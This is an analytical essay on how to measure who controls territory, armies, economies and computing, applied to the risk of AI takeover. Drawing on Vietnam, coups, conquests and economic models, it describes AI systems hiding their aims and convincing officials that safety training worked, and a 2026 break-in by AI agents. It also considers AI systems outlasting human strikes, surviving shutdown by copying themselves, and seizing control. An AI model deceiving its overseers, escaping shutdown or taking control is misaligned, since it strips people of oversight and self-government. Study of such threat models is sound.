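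Information was scarcest where control was most in doubt. The interviewers did not enter any hamlet graded E or VC, because it was too dangerous. Advisers also tended to visit a smaller share of their hamlets where they thought security was poor. Seven of the 11 who thought security in their district was poor had visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who thought it was good. Advisers with fewer hamlets tended to agree more closely with the researchers. The average grades of nine out of ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets were within one letter of the researchers' grades, compared with two of the five who had 80 or more.

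Advisers may also have had a reason to inflate their grades, since an improving district might make them look good. Pool and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The advisers' superiors denied judging them by the grades, and only two of the 40 advisers reported pressure from Vietnamese officials, which had no effect. Grades did not rise steadily during an adviser's tour either. However, much of this evidence was testimony from people with something to lose, and the researchers acknowledged that declines in some hamlets might have gone unreported. The advisers' overall grades were also more favourable than those from other sources, mainly because of their marks for development.

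Warnock (2019), in *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6*, recalls filling in the forms as an adviser in 1972. Some answers were off the cuff and always "no". He tried to improve the answer about friendly artillery fire by having his sergeant draw a circle with a 1,000-metre radius around each hamlet. He also visited a hamlet graded B with an American medical team, and heard that the Viet Cong ran the same kind of clinic there after dark. Only two members of the hamlet's militia had weapons, because nobody trusted the others with them. This is one veteran's memory after almost half a century, but it shows how a hamlet could get a good grade while two governments operated in it.

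From 1970, under a revised system, advisers answered factual questions and a computer assigned the grades, which made it harder to aim for a particular grade. The system remained contentious. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes it as highly controversial from the start. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012) finds weaknesses in centralised, numerical assessment in both Vietnam and Afghanistan, and recommends assessing each place in its own context instead.

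The grades were least informative about whether control would last. By the early 1970s the system classed more than 90% of the population as relatively secure, yet in 1975 South Vietnam fell to a conventional invasion from the North. Because each grade described a hamlet's conditions in a single month, it could not show what kind of attack the hamlet would survive, or whether the government could hold it without American help.

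### Why people cooperate with whoever is in control

In *The Logic of Violence*, a study of civil wars, Kalyvas classifies places by which side can operate in them. In zone 1 the government has full control and rebels cannot get in, and in zone 5 the positions are reversed. In zones 2 and 4 one side dominates, but the other still has secret supporters or visits at night. In zone 3 the two are evenly matched. The resulting maps are messy. He quotes an account of northern Morazán in El Salvador, where some villages belonged to the army, some to the guerrillas, and others to neither or both.

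Kalyvas argues that popular support is usually a result of control rather than its cause, because military strength brings control and control brings cooperation. For example, a farmer who sympathises with the rebels might live next to an army post. The soldiers can protect him, notice whom he meets, and punish him. The rebels can do none of this, so he pays the army's taxes and answers its questions. After ten years, his children may have grown up under no other government.

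Full and permanent control would take far more troops than either side usually has, so both use violence to deter people from helping the enemy. Violence deters best if it is selective, because people who may die whatever they do have no reason to obey. But selective violence requires information, which comes mostly from neighbours, who inform only if someone can protect them from revenge. Kalyvas therefore expects most selective killing in zones 2 and 4, where the dominant side can protect informers and still has enemies to find. He expects little in zones 1 and 5, where few people help the enemy, or in zone 3, where informing is too dangerous. Lancaster points out in a review that this overturns the assumption that the most contested areas are the most violent.

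Kalyvas tested the theory on 1940s villages in the Argolid region of Greece. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used the hamlet grades for a second test and found that insurgents relied on selective violence mainly where they had predominant but not full control, as the theory predicts. This suggests that the grades were not just noise, although the data on control and on killings came from the same reporting system. It is harder to establish that control shaped the violence. If killing works well for one side in a region, that side may soon control the region, which could produce some of the same pattern.

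The theory implies that cooperation and peaceful streets are less useful signs of a takeover than they might seem. Cooperation shows that people think someone can reward or punish them, and may have little to do with consent. Streets can be peaceful because a ruler has no rivals, or because two sides are in a standoff and everyone is afraid to talk. An observer could distinguish these two cases by checking whether officials from the other side can safely spend the night there.

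### What lawyers mean by control

Courts need to know who controls a place to decide who has duties to the people in it. Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 treats territory as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The occupation extends only to places where that authority exists and the army can exercise it.

Courts have differed over how much control an army must exercise to count as occupying territory. In a trial of German generals in 1948, an American court at Nuremberg found that parts of Greece and Yugoslavia remained occupied even while partisans held them, because German forces could have retaken them whenever they wished. In 2005, in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda, the International Court of Justice applied a stricter test, asking whether Ugandan forces had actually replaced the Congolese government's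 authority with their own. It found that they had in Ituri, where a Ugandan commander had set up a new province and appointed its governor, but not in other places where Ugandan troops were present. The Nuremberg test counts power that an army holds but does not use, while the later test mostly does not. Bostrom's concepts of a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton differ in the same way.

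A state can also act through a force that is not its own army. During the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped them plan operations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because it would have needed **effective control** of the particular operations in which they committed them. The court also considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect part of its government, and found too little evidence. The contras had kept fighting after Congress cut off military aid in 1984.

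The United Nations tribunal in The Hague eventually applied a lower standard in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in the Bosnian war. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the government in Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. In 1997 a trial chamber followed the Nicaragua judgment and acquitted him of those charges. In 1999 the appeals chamber required only **overall control**, meaning that Belgrade helped to organise, coordinate or plan the army's operations as well as paying for and equipping it. Belgrade did not have to order each attack. The chamber found that the war was international on this test and convicted him.

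Essentially the same facts about the army came up again in 2007, when the International Court of Justice decided whether Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. The court returned to the effective control test and held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed to prevent it. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a war but thought it too broad for holding a state responsible for each crime.

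These rules apply to states, so extending them to AI is only an analogy. Suppose an AI system pays a militia, supplies its drones and helps plan its campaign, but the militia's commander chooses which villages to raid and burns one that the system never mentioned. The system has overall control of the militia but did not have effective control of that raid. It is unclear whether the militia depends completely on the system until the payments stop. Whether the system occupies the area depends on who collects taxes and settles disputes there.

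Overall control seems the better of the two tests for detecting a takeover. Rulers always leave many decisions to others, and an empire that rules through local elites may not know about most of what they do. A controller would fail the effective control test for thousands of local decisions even if it could stop any of them. But the overall control test can overstate the power of a patron whose clients take its money and ignore its advice. A useful further test is whether the patron has ever ordered its clients to stop doing something they wanted to do, and whether they stopped.

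### Holding power for seven days

To measure control of national governments, political scientists often use lists of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines an attempted coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. The paper lists 457 attempts, 227 of them successful, in 94 countries.

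Powell and Thyne call the one-week threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed a government of their choosing, but this requires knowing what the plotters wanted. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and banned members of the military from standing. Powell's current version of the rule also counts cases in which the plotters' agents hold power.

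Counts of coups depend heavily on the definition used. Powell and Thyne started with 14 earlier lists and rejected 811 alleged coups. Some were rumours, rebellions or protests, and others had no supporting evidence or could not be matched to a specific event. They left out mere plots partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader categories, lists 1,161 events and 472 successful coups.

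These rules would miss much of what writers on AI takeover fear. A president who used an automated army to dissolve parliament would not appear on Powell and Thyne's list, because they exclude seizures of power by the sitting leader. They removed 52 such cases from their candidates. A takeover by the head of an AI company would not count unless elites within the state took part, and neither would one by an AI system acting alone. A hidden takeover would not count because the attempt has to be overt.

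Seven days is also a very low standard of durability. It makes sense for coups because most failures happen quickly, but a group that loses the capital on the ninth day has still succeeded by this rule. The rule also doesn't measure how far the new ruler's orders reach, so a general who held the palace for years while provincial governors kept the taxes would count as successful.

### Control as a guess about other officers

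As Forethought observes, what soldiers do in a coup depends on what they expect one another to do. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed people involved in Ghana's coups, explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this is because most officers care less about their political views than about avoiding a fight within the army and not ending up on the losing side.

Suppose two colonels each command half of an army. If both back the president, each gets 3 points, and if both back a coup, each gets 2. If they choose different sides, they fight and get nothing. If the first colonel thinks there is a chance p that the second will back the coup, he expects 2p points from joining it and 3(1 − p) from staying loyal, so he joins if p is above 60%. Both colonels can therefore end up supporting the coup even though both would prefer the president to survive.

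This is why plotters so often head for the radio station. When they confidently announce that the coup has succeeded, every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Singh calls this "making a fact". Senior officers have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders through normal channels. In Singh's worldwide data, about two-thirds of their attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than a third of those by the lowest ranks. But the Soviet coup of 1991 failed even though the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They looked hesitant on television, and Boris Yeltsin managed to show the country that he was resisting.

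If Singh is right, control of an army consists partly of what its members believe about each other, and it can disappear in an afternoon without anyone losing a weapon. A survey of officers' loyalties could predict the wrong winner. Asking each officer what he thinks the others would do would be more useful. Outside observers can rarely ask this before a coup, which may be one reason coups surprise them.

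AI could help or hinder coup plotters, though both effects are inferences from Singh's theory. A forged video of a general surrendering might persuade his officers that the coup had won, but officers who expect forgeries might stop believing any broadcast, including a real one from the plotters. If an AI workforce were loyal to one leader, guesses about which side was winning would matter much less, because the AI systems would obey that leader regardless.

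### How many enforcers would the world need?

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), Quinlivan counted the soldiers and police that governments had used to keep order. He argued that the number required depends much more on the size of the population and how much protection or control it needs than on the number of guerrillas, because the main task is guarding and watching people.

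Writers often cite Quinlivan for a rule of 20 troops per 1,000 people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, for example, credits him with determining that ratio. His article gives that figure only as the approximate level in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland over 25 years. He calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and says that having enough forces is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

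Applying his ratios to a world of 8.2 billion people gives the following numbers.

| Case | Enforcers per 1,000 people | Same ratio worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 | 19 million |
| Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 164 million |
| Malaya, with the part-time Home Guard | About 58 | 480 million |

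The usual figure of 164 million personnel is about six times the number of people now serving in the world's armed forces. It is extrapolated from two small territories, one of them Malaya, where the ratio of personnel to population nearly triples if the count includes 210,000 home guards, not all of whom had weapons.

Other research supports different estimates of the force needed to control a population. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies and interventions and found that outcomes closely tracked the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Governments with more than ten times as many fighters as the insurgents nearly always won. IDA, an American defence research institute, studied troop density in 41 counterinsurgencies from an army database. One regression on past campaigns gives a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75% at 40. At those densities, controlling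 the world would take 131 million enforcers for a 50% chance of success and 328 million for a 75% chance. If Dupuy's ratio is the better guide, the total depends mainly on how many people fight back. One armed resister per 1,000 people would be 8.2 million worldwide, and outnumbering them ten to one would take 82 million enforcers.

All these totals apply only if the controller has to suppress resistance everywhere. Most states manage with two or three police officers per 1,000 people because most people accept their rule, or at least expect everyone else to obey. A controller that took over existing governments might inherit their police and need few new enforcers. But it would then depend on millions of people who could change sides, so a force ratio is best read as an estimate of how much human help a ruler needs.

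### What machines could take over

Enforcers watch people, decide whom to act against, and use force. The strongest evidence of automation is in watching. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live facial recognition cameras had scanned more than three million faces in a year, leading to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. No team of officers could compare that many faces with a list of wanted people. But officers compiled the list, decided what to do about each alert, and made every arrest.

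Automated force is less advanced. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Human operators controlled the machines from a distance, so the attack reduced the danger to the brigade's soldiers but still needed them. Capturing a trench is also easier to automate than policing a town, where a robot would have to search flats, identify fugitives and protect witnesses. This evidence fits Forethought's judgement that robots would have to improve greatly on those of 2025 to replace soldiers.

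The rest is inference. If watching is half of an enforcer's work and machines do all the watching, the 164 million falls to 82 million. To reach 1.6 million, machines would have to do 99% of all the work, including making arrests, guarding prisoners and repairing one another. Good surveillance therefore does not make a ruler independent unless it also deters resistance. It might, because people who expect cameras to identify them may stay at home, and officers considering a mutiny may stop trusting their phones. But people would also adapt, for example by wearing masks or destroying cameras.

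Automated surveillance could reduce a ruler's dependence on informers sooner. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers for a little over 16 million people, or about 17 staff and informers per 1,000 people. Software that read every message could probably do much of the informers' work, and would not need protection from neighbours who might retaliate. In Kalyvas's terms, a ruler could then use selective violence even in evenly contested areas, where people had been too frightened to inform. All this assumes that the machines obey the ruler, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that this is not guaranteed.

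Automation would also make force ratios harder to interpret. Today, if a country has two police officers per 1,000 people, most people there probably accept the government. If machines did most of the enforcement, a country under near-total control might have the same ratio. An observer would also have to count the machines and find out how long they could keep running if their human technicians stopped coming to work.

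## Measuring control of resources and the economy

Even a fully automated police force would need electricity, chips and spare parts, and whoever supplied them might be able to stop it. Shares of wealth, output and computing power can serve as proxies for control, and economists have better data on them than anyone has on loyalty or obedience. But two actors with the same share can have very different amounts of control. ASML, a Dutch company, accounts for a tiny fraction of the world's output, but nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. A country with a hundred times ASML's output might sell nothing that its neighbours couldn't buy elsewhere.

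### Who controls the world's companies

Ownership gives control most directly inside a company, where the law generally lets whoever holds a majority of the shares decide. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) used this to estimate who controls the world's transnational corporations. They identified 43,060 of these corporations in a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and shareholders, then traced every chain of ownership leading to or from them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders, with just over a million ownership ties.

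In their simplest model, a shareholder with more than half of a company's shares has all the control and the others have none. Control then passes up the chain. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a shipping line with revenue of $1 billion. The family owns only about 26% of the shipping line (0.51 × 0.51), but it can win every vote at both levels, so it controls the full $1 billion. With another holding company in between, its ownership would fall to about 13% and its control would stay the same. In general,

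control of i = sum over companies j of C(i, j) × (revenue of j + control of j)

where C(i, j) is the direct control that shareholder i has over company j, from 0 to 1, and "control of j" is the revenue that j controls through other companies. When companies own shares in each other, this formula counts the same revenue several times, so Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over transnational corporations' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated; the top 4.35% of corporations accounted for 80% of it. A core of 147 corporations held nearly 40% of the control and had almost full control over itself, because its members owned most of one another's shares. The results held up under three models of how ownership becomes control, including some in which minority shareholders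 keep a little control.

About three-quarters of the core were financial companies, so one objection is that many of its members may not want control. An index fund buys shares in every company on a stock index on behalf of its savers, and may have no view on how a shipping line should choose its routes. Vitali and colleagues reply that some evidence shows financial institutions do exert control, and that the top holders are at least in a position to, through votes or private negotiations. That is a fair defence of the figures as a measure of power that holders could use. But they also say that no study had shown, or ruled out, that the core had ever acted as a bloc. The 40% figure is therefore evidence that a small number of companies could direct a large part of the world economy if they agreed, but not that they do agree.

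The study does not discuss AI, but its method, like the voting indices, would miss an AI system that told these companies how to vote. A government could also end the family's control of the shipping line by nationalising it, so a map of corporate control shows who directs business within the limits that states allow.

### Why large countries lose to small ones

Political scientists often compare states by size, because states have no majority shareholder. The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with 20% of the world's people, 5% of its steel production, 5% of its energy consumption and 10% of each of the other three would score 10%.

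Total output and military size can be poor measures of power. At the time of the Opium Wars, China had more than twice Britain's output and military budget and an army of 800,000, but it lost to a British force of about 7,000. Most of China's output went to keeping its people alive, and most of its soldiers were needed at home. According to Hot Air's *China is a paper dragon* (2021), China had an average of 25 local uprisings a year.

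In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley therefore proposes measuring a country's net resources, or what remains after it pays for production, welfare and security. His rough proxy is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, and another has 10 million who each produce $5,000. The first has twice the GDP, $100 billion against $50 billion, but the second scores two and a half times as high on the proxy. Britain scores far higher than China on this measure, although its GDP never overtook China's.

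The proxy seems better than raw size for explaining who wins, but it is crude and can rank a small tax haven above a poor country with a large army. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* criticises the Composite Index because the American navy could still operate in disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade after China had drawn level with the United States on that index. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses a different index and projects it forward under 29 scenarios. China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. The choice of index can therefore move the date of overtaking by decades.

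None of these indices was designed for an economy where machines do most of the work, but Beckley's reasoning can help identify what to measure. Machines need power and repairs but not pensions, so an AI controller might have far more to spare than a human government with the same output. But a controller that had seized power over billions of hostile people might have to use much of its output to guard them, as China's emperors did. GDP per person would not measure either effect. A better measure would be how much of its electricity and machinery the controller used for security.

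### Control may come before growth

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the point of no return could easily come before a sharp rise in economic growth, which many forecasters expect to be the sign that AI has begun to transform the world. Growth and loss of influence would depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so they could arrive years apart and in either order.

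He gives several reasons why growth might be slower. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant strategist. New products need testing and new factories, and established firms resist them, while a seizure of power can be over in days. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves and off the market. And an AI system with hidden aims might at first only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which plenty of respected people would already be saying.

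Kokotajlo also points to the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though the industrial revolution had not begun and world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. In the replies to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo said the objection made him think the example supported his claim less. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world output, because growth would probably speed up there first.

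Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed using growth rates to measure how suddenly AI arrives, was not convinced either. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier ones, so companies could speed up the whole economy with one generation of AI before a much more capable one existed.

Nobody can settle in advance whether an AI takeover would come before or after an economic boom, but measuring control requires only Kokotajlo's weaker claim that growth and takeover are loosely connected. If he is right, an ordinary growth rate of 3% is poor evidence that people are still in charge, and a boom would not show that they had lost control.

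### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth might still be a route to control. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could grow its economy so far beyond all the others that it gained a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

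When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the bigger one stays the same number of times bigger. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson models this with

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take k = 0.01 and two countries of size 2 and 1. After 25 years the larger has three times the output of the smaller, after 40 years six times, and after 49 years 51 times, which is 98% of their combined output. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth down. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

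Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one unit. If the United States had 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leading country would therefore need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks this is plausible for the United States, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

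No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips. But a leading country with more than half of the world's output would keep that share even if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third. If its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

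Davidson worries most about a third problem, the spread of technology. Copying is easier than inventing, which is why Japan and China could catch up so quickly in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 alone made similar models much easier to reproduce. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. Workers in a German factory might use these systems to learn how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson expects only a very determined government to do so, perhaps one that had come to power in a coup, or an alliance trying to leave authoritarian states behind.

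A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less to leak out, because once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument applies better to spying than to exports, because a customer who buys a robot can still take it apart.

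People might also refuse to join a bloc that leaves others behind because of the precedent it would set. If 51 people out of 100 left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

### How long would it take?

The share of output a leader could reach depends on how long its advantage lasts. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of world output and grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) give some support for the 30% rate in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that if AI could do all human work, output growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated. They assume that energy and other hardware would not limit this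 growth.

At the start, the leader's output is one-third of everyone else's. To have 90% of the total it needs nine times everyone else's, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. The ratio grows at 30% − 3% = 27% a year, so

time to reach 90% = ln 27 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 12 years

Other growth rates give very different answers.

| Leader's growth rate | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
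| 10% | 16 | 47 | 81 |
| 20% | 6 | 19 | 33 |
| 30% | 4 | 12 | 21 |

If the others copied the leader's technology after six years and matched its growth from then on, the leader's share of world output would stop rising at about 63%. Davidson suggests that a country that was ahead for a few decades could make its lead permanent by building in space and claiming much of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space, since the others would see what was at stake.

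A company would have a harder time than a country. Davidson imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machines, and then has nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months. Davidson had earlier estimated that doubling would take about a year, in which case the same growth would take nine years, but he later came to think much faster doubling was more plausible.

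### The other ten per cent

In the 12-year calculation, the countries whose share of world output falls from 75% to 10% grow by 3% a year and end up about 44% richer than they started. They could still have their parliaments, tax offices and armies, and possibly nuclear weapons. The leader would have no right to tax them, and its laws would not apply in their courts.

A leader with ninety per cent of output could probably gain control, for instance by building an enormous army or buying the companies that its neighbours depend on. But it would have to act, and its actions would leave evidence that does not appear in output figures. It might also fail. North Korea has a very small economy, yet countries with much larger ones have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Ninety per cent of output is therefore best read as a sign that the leader has the resources to attempt to gain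 control.

It is also unclear who would control the 90%. A country's output belongs to millions of firms and households, and Davidson expects competition among American companies to work against any national plan. AI might change this. Growiec and Prettner see a strong force towards central decisions, because one AI program can run on every available machine, whereas nobody can copy a human brain. They think one system might therefore eventually dominate the others. If the same system ran most of the leader's firms, the country would be closer to a single agent, but GDP would look the same either way.

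The percentage also depends on the prices used to value output. Suppose one country makes computing a thousand times cheaper and produces a thousand times as much of it. Its computing industry is the same size as before at the new prices, but at the old prices it has grown a thousandfold and may be much larger than the rest of the world economy. A forecast that some country or AI system will have 90% of world output is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which prices it uses.

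### Could AI systems manage without people?

Workers can stop an economy of any size by staying at home. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, proposed a milestone at which human workers would no longer have this power over AI systems. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population would need robots to maintain its power stations and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. Eventually it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out.

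The test covers both what AI systems run and what they could learn to run. A system that knew how to operate power stations would not pass if people still operated all of them and there were no robots to do the work.

In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides the path to this point into stages. In a factory where people and AI together make 1,000 chips a day, output would currently fall to zero if the people left. Cotra calls the first stage *adequacy*, when the AI alone can make any chips, even ten a day. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, as it would if the factory made 400 chips a day without people and 300 without AI. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because they would only get in the way, as a human advising a chess program does now.

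Cotra applies the three stages to two activities, AI research and AI production, which covers everything from power stations to chip factories. She would not be very surprised if AI had already reached adequacy in research. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies built enough robots. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on an automated army, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years.

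In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robot company has since grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. He points out that robots still lack anything like a human hand, and that a robot whose elbow wears out every week is of little use. Much of what chip workers know is also not in any manual, and he thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could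 rediscover it by trial and error.

### When people's work gives them a veto

Cotra and Lee also discuss an earlier stage at which AI systems would still need some people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Cotra suggests that perhaps a thousand people would be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because people would have to be on site for problems such as a jammed machine at a mine in Chile or a cable that needs connecting under a house. He agrees that such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but hopes that people would not put up with it.

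How much control an AI system has depends on whether the people who keep it running would accept its rule. If miners, technicians and power engineers can refuse to work, they can prevent it from surviving, regardless of who is legally in charge. An AI system that depends on them has complete control only if it can compel them so reliably that their refusal makes no difference. At the ratio of security forces to residents in Malaya and Northern Ireland, guarding ten million workers would take about 200,000 enforcers. If those enforcers were people, the AI system would depend on them too.

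Some workers are much harder to compel than others. A camera can show whether a porter has moved a box, but it may not show that a technician has let a chipmaking machine drift slightly out of adjustment, and she can blame the faulty chips on wear. A thousand irreplaceable technicians might therefore have more power over an AI system than ten million porters. A count of the people an AI population needs would be more useful if it separated workers by how hard they are to compel.

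The outcome of a strike also depends on who can hold out longer. If the AI systems had enough spare parts to run for 18 months without human help, but the cities they supply had food for only three weeks, the workers would have to give in first, even though the AI systems were far from self-sufficient. With a year of stored food and only a month of spare parts, the workers would probably win. Cotra accepts that AI systems might keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and being able to outlast a strike is one way they could do so.

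### Who could switch off the computers?

AI systems run on chips, so a company's share of the world's AI computing power is a possible alternative to its share of GDP as a measure of control over AI, but it can understate the control of a company with better software. Davidson's company with a monopoly on the best AI might secure its lead by buying up most of that computing power. However, a company with only 20% of the chips would do about 71% of the useful AI work if its software were ten times as efficient as everyone else's.

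Ownership also doesn't show who can stop the chips. If an AI company rents 100,000 of them from a cloud provider, the provider can lock the company out, the company chooses which model runs on them, the grid operator can cut the power, and a government can give orders to all three. Several parties can therefore stop the work, but that doesn't mean they can direct it. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Cotra describes as the bottleneck in making AI chips, could stop supplying new ones, but those already in data centres would keep running until they wore out.

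The approach Vitali and colleagues took to companies suggests a better measure, though they did not apply it to computing. One could list everyone able to shut down each large data centre, then find the smallest group that could together stop 80% of the world's AI computing power. If four companies owned that 80% and all their data centres were in one country, a count of owners would give a group of four, but this measure would give a group of one, because the country's government could shut down all the data centres.

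The result would be an upper limit on human control, since a government might not dare to use its power, and an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere could survive the shutdown. The number would also be hard to interpret on its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can monopolise advanced AI. That would make it harder for one government to seize power with AI, but several governments would have to agree before an AI system could be shut down everywhere.

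## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as reference cases

Between 1519 and 1521, a Spanish expedition that began with about 500 men brought down an empire of several million people in Mexico, an outcome that measures of wealth and military strength would have predicted poorly. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses this conquest and two others from the same period to argue that an AI system might take over the world with only a modest advantage. Historians also know what happened in the following centuries, so the same cases can show how much the conquerors controlled after they won.

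### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in defiance of his superiors. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army, but the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, and in the summer of 1520 he had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against an Aztec force of between 80,000 and 300,000, and the city fell that August.

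Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than that of the Aztecs, but an epidemic had swept through it, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and held him hostage for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco.

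The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. His opponents were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with conquest. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports along the African coast. The conquerors succeeded even though they knew little about the places they attacked and often fought one another. Pizarro's men had a civil war before they had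 finished conquering the Incas.

Kokotajlo wrote the post after reading Wikipedia articles, and he says he is not a historian. He found Afonso by predicting that a third example would exist and then searching for one, which leaves the argument open to selection bias. He replies that luck is unlikely to explain three such conquests by people from one small region in one short period.

### Does a conqueror have to be stronger than everyone else?

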